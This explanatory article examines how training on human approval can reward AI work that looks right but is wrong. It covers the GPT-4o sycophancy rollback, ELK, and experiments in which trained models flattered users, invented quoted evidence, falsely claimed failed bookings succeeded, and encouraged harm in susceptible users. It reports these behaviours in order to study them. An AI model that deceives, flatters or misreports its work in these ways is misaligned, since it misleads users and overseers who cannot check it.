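# AI work that people approve but cannot check

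## How work can win approval without being correct

AI systems now write software, review scientific literature and advise on business decisions for people who often cannot check the result. These people may lack the expertise, or checking may take as long as redoing the work. They therefore accept or reject the work based on what they can see, such as whether the argument is coherent or the code runs. AI companies train models on people's ratings, and they decide which version to release partly by how much people like it and keep using it. Since at least 2019, some researchers have worried that training and product decisions could come to favour work that looks right over work that is right. Ratings and sales would then rise while errors went unnoticed and unreported.

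Suppose a chain of shops asks an AI system whether to open a second warehouse. The system produces a twelve-page analysis that recommends going ahead but counts the same transport savings twice. The manager, who turned to AI because nobody on the staff could do such an analysis, gives it five stars. The warehouse opens and earns somewhat less than forecast, but fuel prices also changed that year, and nobody connects the shortfall with the double counting. The vendor receives a five-star rating and no complaint. If it trains its next model on ratings like this one, the model will learn from the flawed analysis as an example of good work.

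In this example, the analysis is correct if it does what the manager asked, judged by the best evidence available, however hard that evidence is to get. Approval means that a user, rater or manager accepts the work. The five stars, continued use and a company's decision to adopt the product are all forms of approval. Ground truth is the known right answer used to score a judgement, like the key to an exam. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept as correct, and an undetected error is one that the people relying on the work do not notice.

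Human approval shapes training largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People score a model's outputs or pick the better of two. Having people judge every output in a long training run would be far too slow, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a person would give. Training then adjusts the main model to make outputs that the reward model scores highly more likely. This process uses the correct answer only if the raters know it. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns that preference along with their sounder ones. Developers also train on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes a set of tests, but how much these help depends on how good the tests are.

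### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has two versions. Version 1 is right 60% of the time, and users accept 40% of its wrong answers. Version 2 is right only 55% of the time, but it writes more persuasively, and users accept 70% of its wrong answers. Out of every 100 answers, users accept on average 16 of version 1's 40 wrong answers and 31.5 of version 2's 45. If they also accept every correct answer, they approve 76 answers from version 1 and 86.5 from version 2.

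| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 70% |
| Approval | 76% | 86.5% |
| Noticed errors | 24% | 13.5% |
| Undetected errors | 16% | 31.5% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 21% | 36% |

Version 2 would look better on both ratings and complaints, although undetected errors have nearly doubled. If *c* is the share of correct answers and *f* is the false positive rate, approval is *c* + (1 − *c*)*f* and noticed errors are (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*). These always add up to one, so the fall in complaints adds no evidence beyond the rise in ratings. An approval rate of 86.5% could come from a model that is right 86.5% of the time and whose users catch every mistake, or from a model that is never right and whose users catch 13.5% of its mistakes.

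The formula also shows how much approval rises when either quantity increases. Starting from version 1, one more percentage point of correctness adds 0.6 points of approval, and one more point on the false positive rate adds 0.4. Starting from version 2, the figures are 0.3 and 0.45. When the false positive rate is higher than the share of correct answers, becoming more persuasive raises approval more, point for point, than becoming more correct. The formula doesn't measure how hard it is to gain a point of either. Real users also reject some correct answers, so real complaint figures are harder to interpret than these.

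*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a test as sound for a given goal when every output that passes the test also meets the goal. User approval is therefore sound only when its false positive rate is zero, meaning that users never approve incorrect work. A sound test stays sound when it is made stricter, because this can only reduce the set of outputs that pass. Making an unsound test stricter may not make it sound, since a stricter rater may reject the clumsy wrong answers and still approve the polished ones.

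### Where the idea comes from

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes the popular version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", but warns that it oversimplifies. The paper gives the example of a bounty on rat tails, after which people saw tailless rats running around the city. It also describes an AI agent in a boat-racing game that earned its reward for hitting targets and pursued them instead of racing round the course. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

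Even a strong correlation between a measure and a goal is weak evidence of what will happen when someone pushes the measure as high as it will go. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes several ways the link can fail, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) summarises four of them, all of which apply to ratings. A developer who keeps the best-rated of a thousand answers is selecting partly for the raters' random mistakes. Raters who judge schoolwork well may judge research badly, so the link can hold in every case anyone has tested and fail outside them. Right answers may tend to come with citations, but adding citations to a wrong answer doesn't make it right. Other people also adapt to the measure, as when a vendor who knows that buyers go by star ratings asks for them when customers are happiest.

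*What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, forecasts how this problem will affect society. Someone who wants to persuade a voter to support a candidate can try many approaches and see which work, but someone who wants to help the voter decide whether to support that candidate can't learn this way, because no quick signal shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws similar contrasts between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between making people feel less uncertain and increasing their knowledge. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for ones that improve the measure. Part I of the essay calls the outcome a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in which the pursuit of proxies such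 as corporate profit moves events further and further from what people intended.

In the comments under the essay, Christiano wrote that AI developers can probably build systems that avoid actions which would look bad on video, and that the videos will still look fine when things have gone wrong. To see the problem, people would have to engage with facts too complicated for them to follow. Christiano also said the median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the essay describes a failure its author thought less likely than not.

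Christiano's later story *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how incident reports could stop. People in the story can no longer evaluate factory designs or investment arguments, so they judge by results. At first they discover the failures, such as an AI financial adviser putting a client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory colluding with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Developers respond sensibly by penalising any result that later turns out to be fraudulent, adding sensors, and auditing the auditors. Each fix works, but together they train the systems to ensure that nobody ever reports trouble, which a system can achieve either by doing good work or by failing where no sensor can detect it. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real systems, but it is useful because it shows how this problem could arise without anyone doing anything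 stupid.

In an interview with Daniel Filan the same year, Christiano compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees no results, and can never find out what is happening or whom to hold accountable.

An AI system may itself contain the information that people can't see from outside. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get that information out. They imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose footage they would approve. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. Yet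 the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its workings, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly.

The obvious remedy is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers for simple cases, where they understand everything that happened, and hope that the reporter also answers truthfully in harder ones. But two different kinds of reporter do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree on the simple cases, but on a hard case where tampering would fool a person, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

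Human error makes the problem worse. If a person labels even one training case wrongly, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets full marks, while the direct translator loses marks for giving the true answer. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which a questioner asks an AI for a superintelligent insight. The AI calculates what the questioner is most likely to believe and blames everything on the questioner's outgroup.

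Fixes are harder to find than one might expect. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, and then describe it. The centre looks for the worst case, so it rejects a proposal that has even one plausible way to fail. That standard is demanding, and a proposal's failure to meet it tells us little about how often ordinary training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce.

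### The objection from earlier technology

In 2019 a LessWrong user called Grue_Slinky answered Christiano's essay with *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*. Its main objection is that people always overuse a new method but soon notice where it doesn't fit. For example, in the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve many optimisation problems. He later used it to plan a diet, and announced that supper would be whatever the IBM 701 computer prescribed. The computer prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. He struck vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky also argues that computers have been optimising measurable things for decades without making anyone forget about love or justice.

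The critique also argues that no particular evidence for the forecast had appeared by the end of the 2010s, although a lot of machine learning was already in use. It adds that Christiano gives no special reason to worry about measurability over machine learning's other weaknesses, such as its need for huge datasets.

Commenters gave two replies to the historical point. The first was that Christiano's scenario applies only when AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has no historical precedent. That may be true, but it also means that almost no evidence available now could test the forecast. The second reply is better. Dantzig's program only made recommendations, which he could ignore, so trying it carried little risk, whereas newer systems act on the world and make subtler mistakes.

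The disagreement seems to depend on how subtle the errors are. People can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is wrong without any training in nutrition. In the terms of the worked example, the false positive rate for that menu was zero, and a history of similar errors shows only that people correct the errors they can see. A diet short of one vitamin would have been a harder test. A modern case falls somewhere in between. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a commercial ranking system whose stated goal was relevant and useful content, but which drifted towards whatever drew clicks and quick interactions. The failure showed only in slow signals that other teams owned and seldom sampled.

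In 2019 it was fair to complain that evidence was missing. There is more to examine now, including a GPT-4o model update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Four questions for any case

What happens with a particular piece of AI work depends on the work and the people who receive it, so Christiano's forecast and Dantzig's vinegar example are not enough to predict it. Answering four questions provides most of the relevant facts.

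1. Could the approver tell right from wrong? The answer belongs to a person, a task and an amount of time taken together. A programmer with a free afternoon may catch a bug that the same programmer misses in five minutes.

2. Would events reveal the error in time? Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) takes car safety as the fortunate case, because faulty steering will probably show up on a quiet road before anyone takes the car into traffic. "In time" means before people have acted on the work in ways they can't reverse. For a developer it also means before the ratings have gone into training the next model.

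3. Could anyone trace the error to the AI's work? The warehouse earned less than the forecast, but fuel prices had moved in the same year, and nobody connected the shortfall with the double counting. Records don't always help. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* reports on a risk-scoring system that flagged the right cases, while the software meant to explain its decisions credited them to geography instead of to the behaviour that had actually triggered them. Engineers debugged the wrong feature, and the audit documents recorded a false cause.

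4. Did anyone measure correctness separately from approval? This takes ground truth, or an expensive approximation to it such as a panel of experts with plenty of time. Without it, a satisfied customer is consistent with both versions of the model in the worked example.

Approval of incorrect work is most worrying when the approver can't tell that the work is wrong, later events don't reveal the error in time, and nobody can trace the failure back to it. If any one of these conditions doesn't hold, the error can be discovered. Measuring the false positive rate separately means people don't have to guess it.

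### How to study an error that nobody notices

Experimenters can study mistakes that judges miss by choosing tasks whose answers are known, such as exam questions with a key or programming problems with a thorough set of tests. They show the AI's answers to judges who don't have the key and who work under a time limit, and the judges accept or reject each one. The experimenters then compare the answers and verdicts with the key to measure correctness and the false positive rate separately. They do this before and after training the model on approval to see what the training changes. With the invented figures above, they would see correctness fall from 60% to 55% and the false positive rate rise from 40% to 70%, while the dashboard would show only a rise in approval.

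The method is limited because it needs tasks with an answer key, and the worry is mainly about work that nobody has managed to check. The judges' ignorance is also partly artificial, since many would catch the error if they had another hour or the source text. How far a result from such judges applies to a board of directors reading an AI's strategy paper is a matter of opinion. The same doubt applies to research on scalable oversight, which aims to let people judge work by systems more capable than themselves and often uses the same method.

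Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent is a random audit. Karnofsky describes one as a training method in which reviewers try extra hard to find the right answers to some randomly chosen questions, and give the model an extra penalty for any wrong answer they would otherwise have believed. A company could use the same procedure just to measure how often accepted answers are wrong. If its reviewers could establish the truth, auditing 100 accepted answers from each version in the worked example would find about 21 wrong ones for version 1 and about 36 for version 2, which is enough to overturn the conclusion drawn from the dashboard.

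Suppose a developer changes its training method and then catches its model deceiving less often. Karnofsky points out that the model may now deceive less, hide its deceptions better, or deceive only where it predicts it won't be caught. Random audits work well against the third behavior, because the model can't predict where the checks will fall, but they don't help with wrong answers that are convincing enough to pass the audit.

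## The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. On 28 April the company began withdrawing it because it was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

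OpenAI published two accounts of the episode within days, and New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Together, these sources show what the company measured before the launch and how it weighed the results.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o in two steps. It first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. Then it runs reinforcement learning, scoring each answer with several reward signals. These measure whether the answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like the answer. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

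The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this feedback useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update's other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

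A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal makes up 10% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.68 overall and the flattering one 0.53. At 40% both score 0.62, and above that training favours flattery, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.

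OpenAI's two posts also leave it unclear how new the thumbs signal was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, and said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second called the signal an addition. Both could be true if earlier updates used the same feedback in some other way.

OpenAI then put the updated model through four kinds of check:

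- Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model and judged how it came across.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, though it used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.
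- A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old version.

None of the checks required for release tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec told models to avoid it.

### The decision to launch

The offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good, but some of the expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch the update anyway, and said in its second post that this was the wrong call.

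OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions of the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the standout was a version staff called HH. Four employees told them that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The share of people returning each day or week had by then become an important measure at the company. OpenAI's own account mentions only "usage patterns", so the article's sources give engagement a larger part in the decision than OpenAI does.

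The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had identified the problem before launch and lacked only a measurement of it to compare with the A/B results.

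The decision to release the update was harder than it looks in hindsight. The AI newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and points out that models often feel odd and that it is hard to tell what, if anything, is wrong with them. A company that delayed every launch that made a tester uneasy would delay many good models.

Still, the A/B result deserved less weight than OpenAI gave it. OpenAI had both trained and tested the model partly on thumbs ratings, so good scores couldn't rule out the problem the testers had raised.

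### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

OpenAI monitored feedback and internal signals over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

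OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version with more balanced responses. That version, called GG internally, dated from late March. Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The public outcry led OpenAI to withdraw the most sycophantic version, but a milder one stayed in place for hundreds of millions of people.

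The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The reporters describe the chatbot acting as a yes-man for some users through the spring and summer, so these cases can't be blamed on a version that was live for about four days. The cases also don't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

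### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give spot checks more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In the first post, it had said it would change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

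There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI kept these promises. It said in May 2025 that it was adding the sycophancy tests, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm that work on them had already begun and that the company saw an urgent need to speed it up. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing seven months after the rollback, mention no launch that OpenAI had blocked because of a model's behaviour, which would be the clearest sign that the company was enforcing the new rule.

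They do report that the commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose the chatbot's personality. A team with a target for daily users has a reason to want a model that people enjoy agreeing with, though none of this shows that the company went back to rewarding flattery.

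### Training a model on users' approval

Months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown what thumbs ratings can teach a model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and had it talk to users simulated by language models, which rated each answer from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these, collected new conversations and repeated this until ratings stopped rising. They then kept the highest-rated version, as a developer probably would.

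In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, it often claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described urges to gamble, drink or steal and rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to give it. In a third, it left out the drawbacks of harmful choices users were considering. In the last, it agreed with political views, however extreme.

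Assuming that every user rewards bad advice is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy-like setting with as few as 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. At first, it could read a note describing the user's character, such as being easily convinced. But it also learned to treat the two groups differently when the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. When nothing at the start of the conversation distinguished the groups, the model had to work out which kind of user it was talking to and made more mistakes. Its conversations were harmful 75% of the time with susceptible users and 20% of the time with the others.

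Average ratings and ordinary spot checks would be poor at finding this. If 2% of users were susceptible, someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from a susceptible user. An expert tester who writes like an expert might never trigger the behaviour. Standard sycophancy tests didn't detect it either. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently on those tests from the original model.

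The researchers tried two remedies, with disappointing results. Mixing in ordinary safety-training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's benchmark scores, so it would have made the model look safer than it was. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

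No real people gave ratings in this experiment, and the booking tool failed every time. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but it does not measure how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of users are susceptible. That seems right, since the result does not depend on most people rewarding bad advice.

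### How people rate a sycophantic model

Experiments suggest that the preference for flattery isn't limited to a few gullible people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight turns.

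People who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted it 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by about 25% in the live chats, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

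Most participants don't seem to have noticed the flattery. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) notes that they rated both kinds of AI as equally objective, perhaps because the models seldom explicitly told users they were right. One user asked about having spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that the behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship beyond money.

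The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from people disliking criticism. A forum's verdict is also a weaker standard than ground truth. But whatever causes the gap, a company running an A/B test would see better ratings and more return visits for the model that endorses users.

A more recent study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), separates the two explanations a little. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer to a factual question, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss a policy question or to get feedback on an email. They rated the accurate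 version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the one with no special instructions.

This suggests that the ordinary model was already agreeable enough that being more so would win no more approval, and that participants mainly penalised candour. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from extra flattery. It also measured accuracy on factual questions that participants never saw, so they didn't approve the wrong answers to those questions. The final quality of their emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

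### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Measurements from 2026 show that models are still sycophantic, though how much depends on what researchers count. Anthropic used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), 9% of the conversations contained sycophantic behaviour, but the share was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, two subjects on which users are unlikely to be able to check the answers.

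In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give in to a persistent user. A language model played the user, who was confidently mistaken and made a new argument at each turn, for up to 25 turns. In 100 conversations the mistake was a false factual belief, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and in another 100 it was a stereotype. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the mistaken view as its own.

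| | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-belief figures include cases, between 2% and 8% depending on the model, in which the model never gave the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own score, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. The results may not reflect ordinary use, since few real users argue for 25 turns about traffic lights.

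The researchers could read the written reasoning of some models. In 50 to 89% of the cases they analysed where these models gave in, the reasoning still contained the correct position. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that agreeing about the traffic lights would be a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply didn't include one. More knowledge wouldn't fix errors of this kind, because the model already had the right answer.

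### Why this failure surfaced within days

People may like flattery and often fail to notice it, but users still forced OpenAI to act in a weekend, probably because they were seeing praise for other people's ideas. Someone in an A/B test sees praise for their own idea, which can feel deserved, while someone on social media sees a chatbot praising a stranger's soggy cereal cafe. The person who asked about the cafe also knew the right answer beforehand and was testing the chatbot, and anyone who saw the reply could judge it.

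Other circumstances made the fault easier to notice and correct. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, who could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier. The fault was visible in the reply itself, so people could notice it without waiting for a business to fail and then working out why. OpenAI could also restore an earlier version.

Most of these advantages would disappear if only an expert could see the error. A screenshot of the double-counted savings in the warehouse analysis would mean nothing to most readers, and an accountant who spotted the mistake would have to persuade them that it was one. Few people could write an equivalent of the soggy cereal question, because only an expert would know the right answer in advance. The manager would still press thumbs-up, and expert testers hired for their sense of a model's tone would have no reason to suspect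 a problem.

Scale would still help somewhat, since 500 million users include many accountants. Offline evaluations would also help, because in mathematics and coding they can use questions with known answers. If an update made a model generally worse at arithmetic, OpenAI would probably find out before launch, more reliably than it found the flattery. It has no comparable check for work without an answer key, such as a forecast or a strategy paper. Once someone noticed that a model did such work badly, OpenAI could roll it back in about a day, but customers would already have acted on its advice.

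## The disputed experiment on training models with human ratings

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) is the best-known test of whether training on human ratings makes wrong answers more convincing. People judged the answers, whereas the earlier experiment on thumbs ratings had used simulated users. After the model was trained, they approved more of its answers, although the answers were correct about as often as before. In December 2025, three other researchers argued that faults in the training set-up may have produced much of the effect.

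### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse when they discuss a model's reward. The first is true correctness, which is usually too expensive to establish at scale. The second is human judgement, meaning one person's verdict under a time limit. The third is the training proxy, a reward model or another automatic stand-in for human judgement.

The researchers hypothesized that a model could learn to exploit human weaknesses that the proxy had acquired, and that the same tricks would then work on people. That would be worse than ordinary reward hacking, where the model fools only the proxy and people can still look at its output and reject it.

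### The tasks, the models and the judges

The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 4,000 words. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

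The researchers started with two models of 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and first trained them to imitate good answers. They then ran reinforcement learning with three different proxies:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study.
- A general reward model, also for reading, learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.
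- For programming, no large set of human verdicts existed, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. On average people wrote 2.4 simple tests. The proxy therefore gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

The programming proxy, which was whether a program passed two easy tests, imitated the judges well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one judge and another. Whether the program was actually correct predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

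Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They had the passage but only three minutes per question, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning. The researchers had already dropped applicants who were careless or agreed with everything.

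### What changed after training

Correctness barely moved in any of the three set-ups. The judges' verdicts changed a good deal.

| | Reading, task-specific proxy | Reading, general proxy | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

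The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on harder questions. In the first column, judges choosing between two answers did worse than chance. This is partly an artefact of the researchers treating "unsure" as a rejection, which counts as an error whenever the answer is right.

The judges kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible people did not drive the averages. The programming result is the weakest statistically, because it rests on ten judges and only just passes the usual test of significance.

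Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they used reinforcement learning to train on true correctness instead of a proxy. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less. On reading questions the arguments became unconvincing, presumably because the training didn't reward persuasiveness, and judges often said they were unsure. This is evidence that the flawed proxies caused the problem.

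### How the models misled people

On the reading task, both versions made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals. The earlier version defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' costs. The trained version produced passages laid out as quotations, with researchers' names, dates and sums in the billions, and a judge agreed with it because of the statistics. The trained version also stuck to its choice, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error.

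The trained model's programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges gave up following the code and relied on tests. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the first test the judge wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests but passed every test the judge wrote. Judges also tended to look for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of those.

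The researchers then tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier study had used this method on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its instructions. The probe scored 99.3% in that study, where guessing would score 50%. On the trained programming model, it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent's flaws depended on a trigger the model had to recognise, while an ordinary model may have no internal sign that its program is wrong.

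### The missing story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this work. Carroll had co-written the study of simulated users and thumbs ratings, and all three accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they object to this experiment as evidence of it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that they reran the original code and got the original pattern of the proxy's score rising while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

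When they read the code, they found two problems with the reading task. First, the reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. Without the story, a reward model can't check an answer against the text and can only score how plausible the argument sounds.

Second, the model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each story (a token is a word or part of one), out of an average of about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether each shortened story still contained enough to answer the question, and it judged that 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories did not. A model that can't work out the answer from the text can still choose an option and argue for it well.

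They then changed the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama-2 with Llama-3.1, which can process much longer texts, had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had ended near 50%. The proxy's score rose too, but this time because the answers were better.

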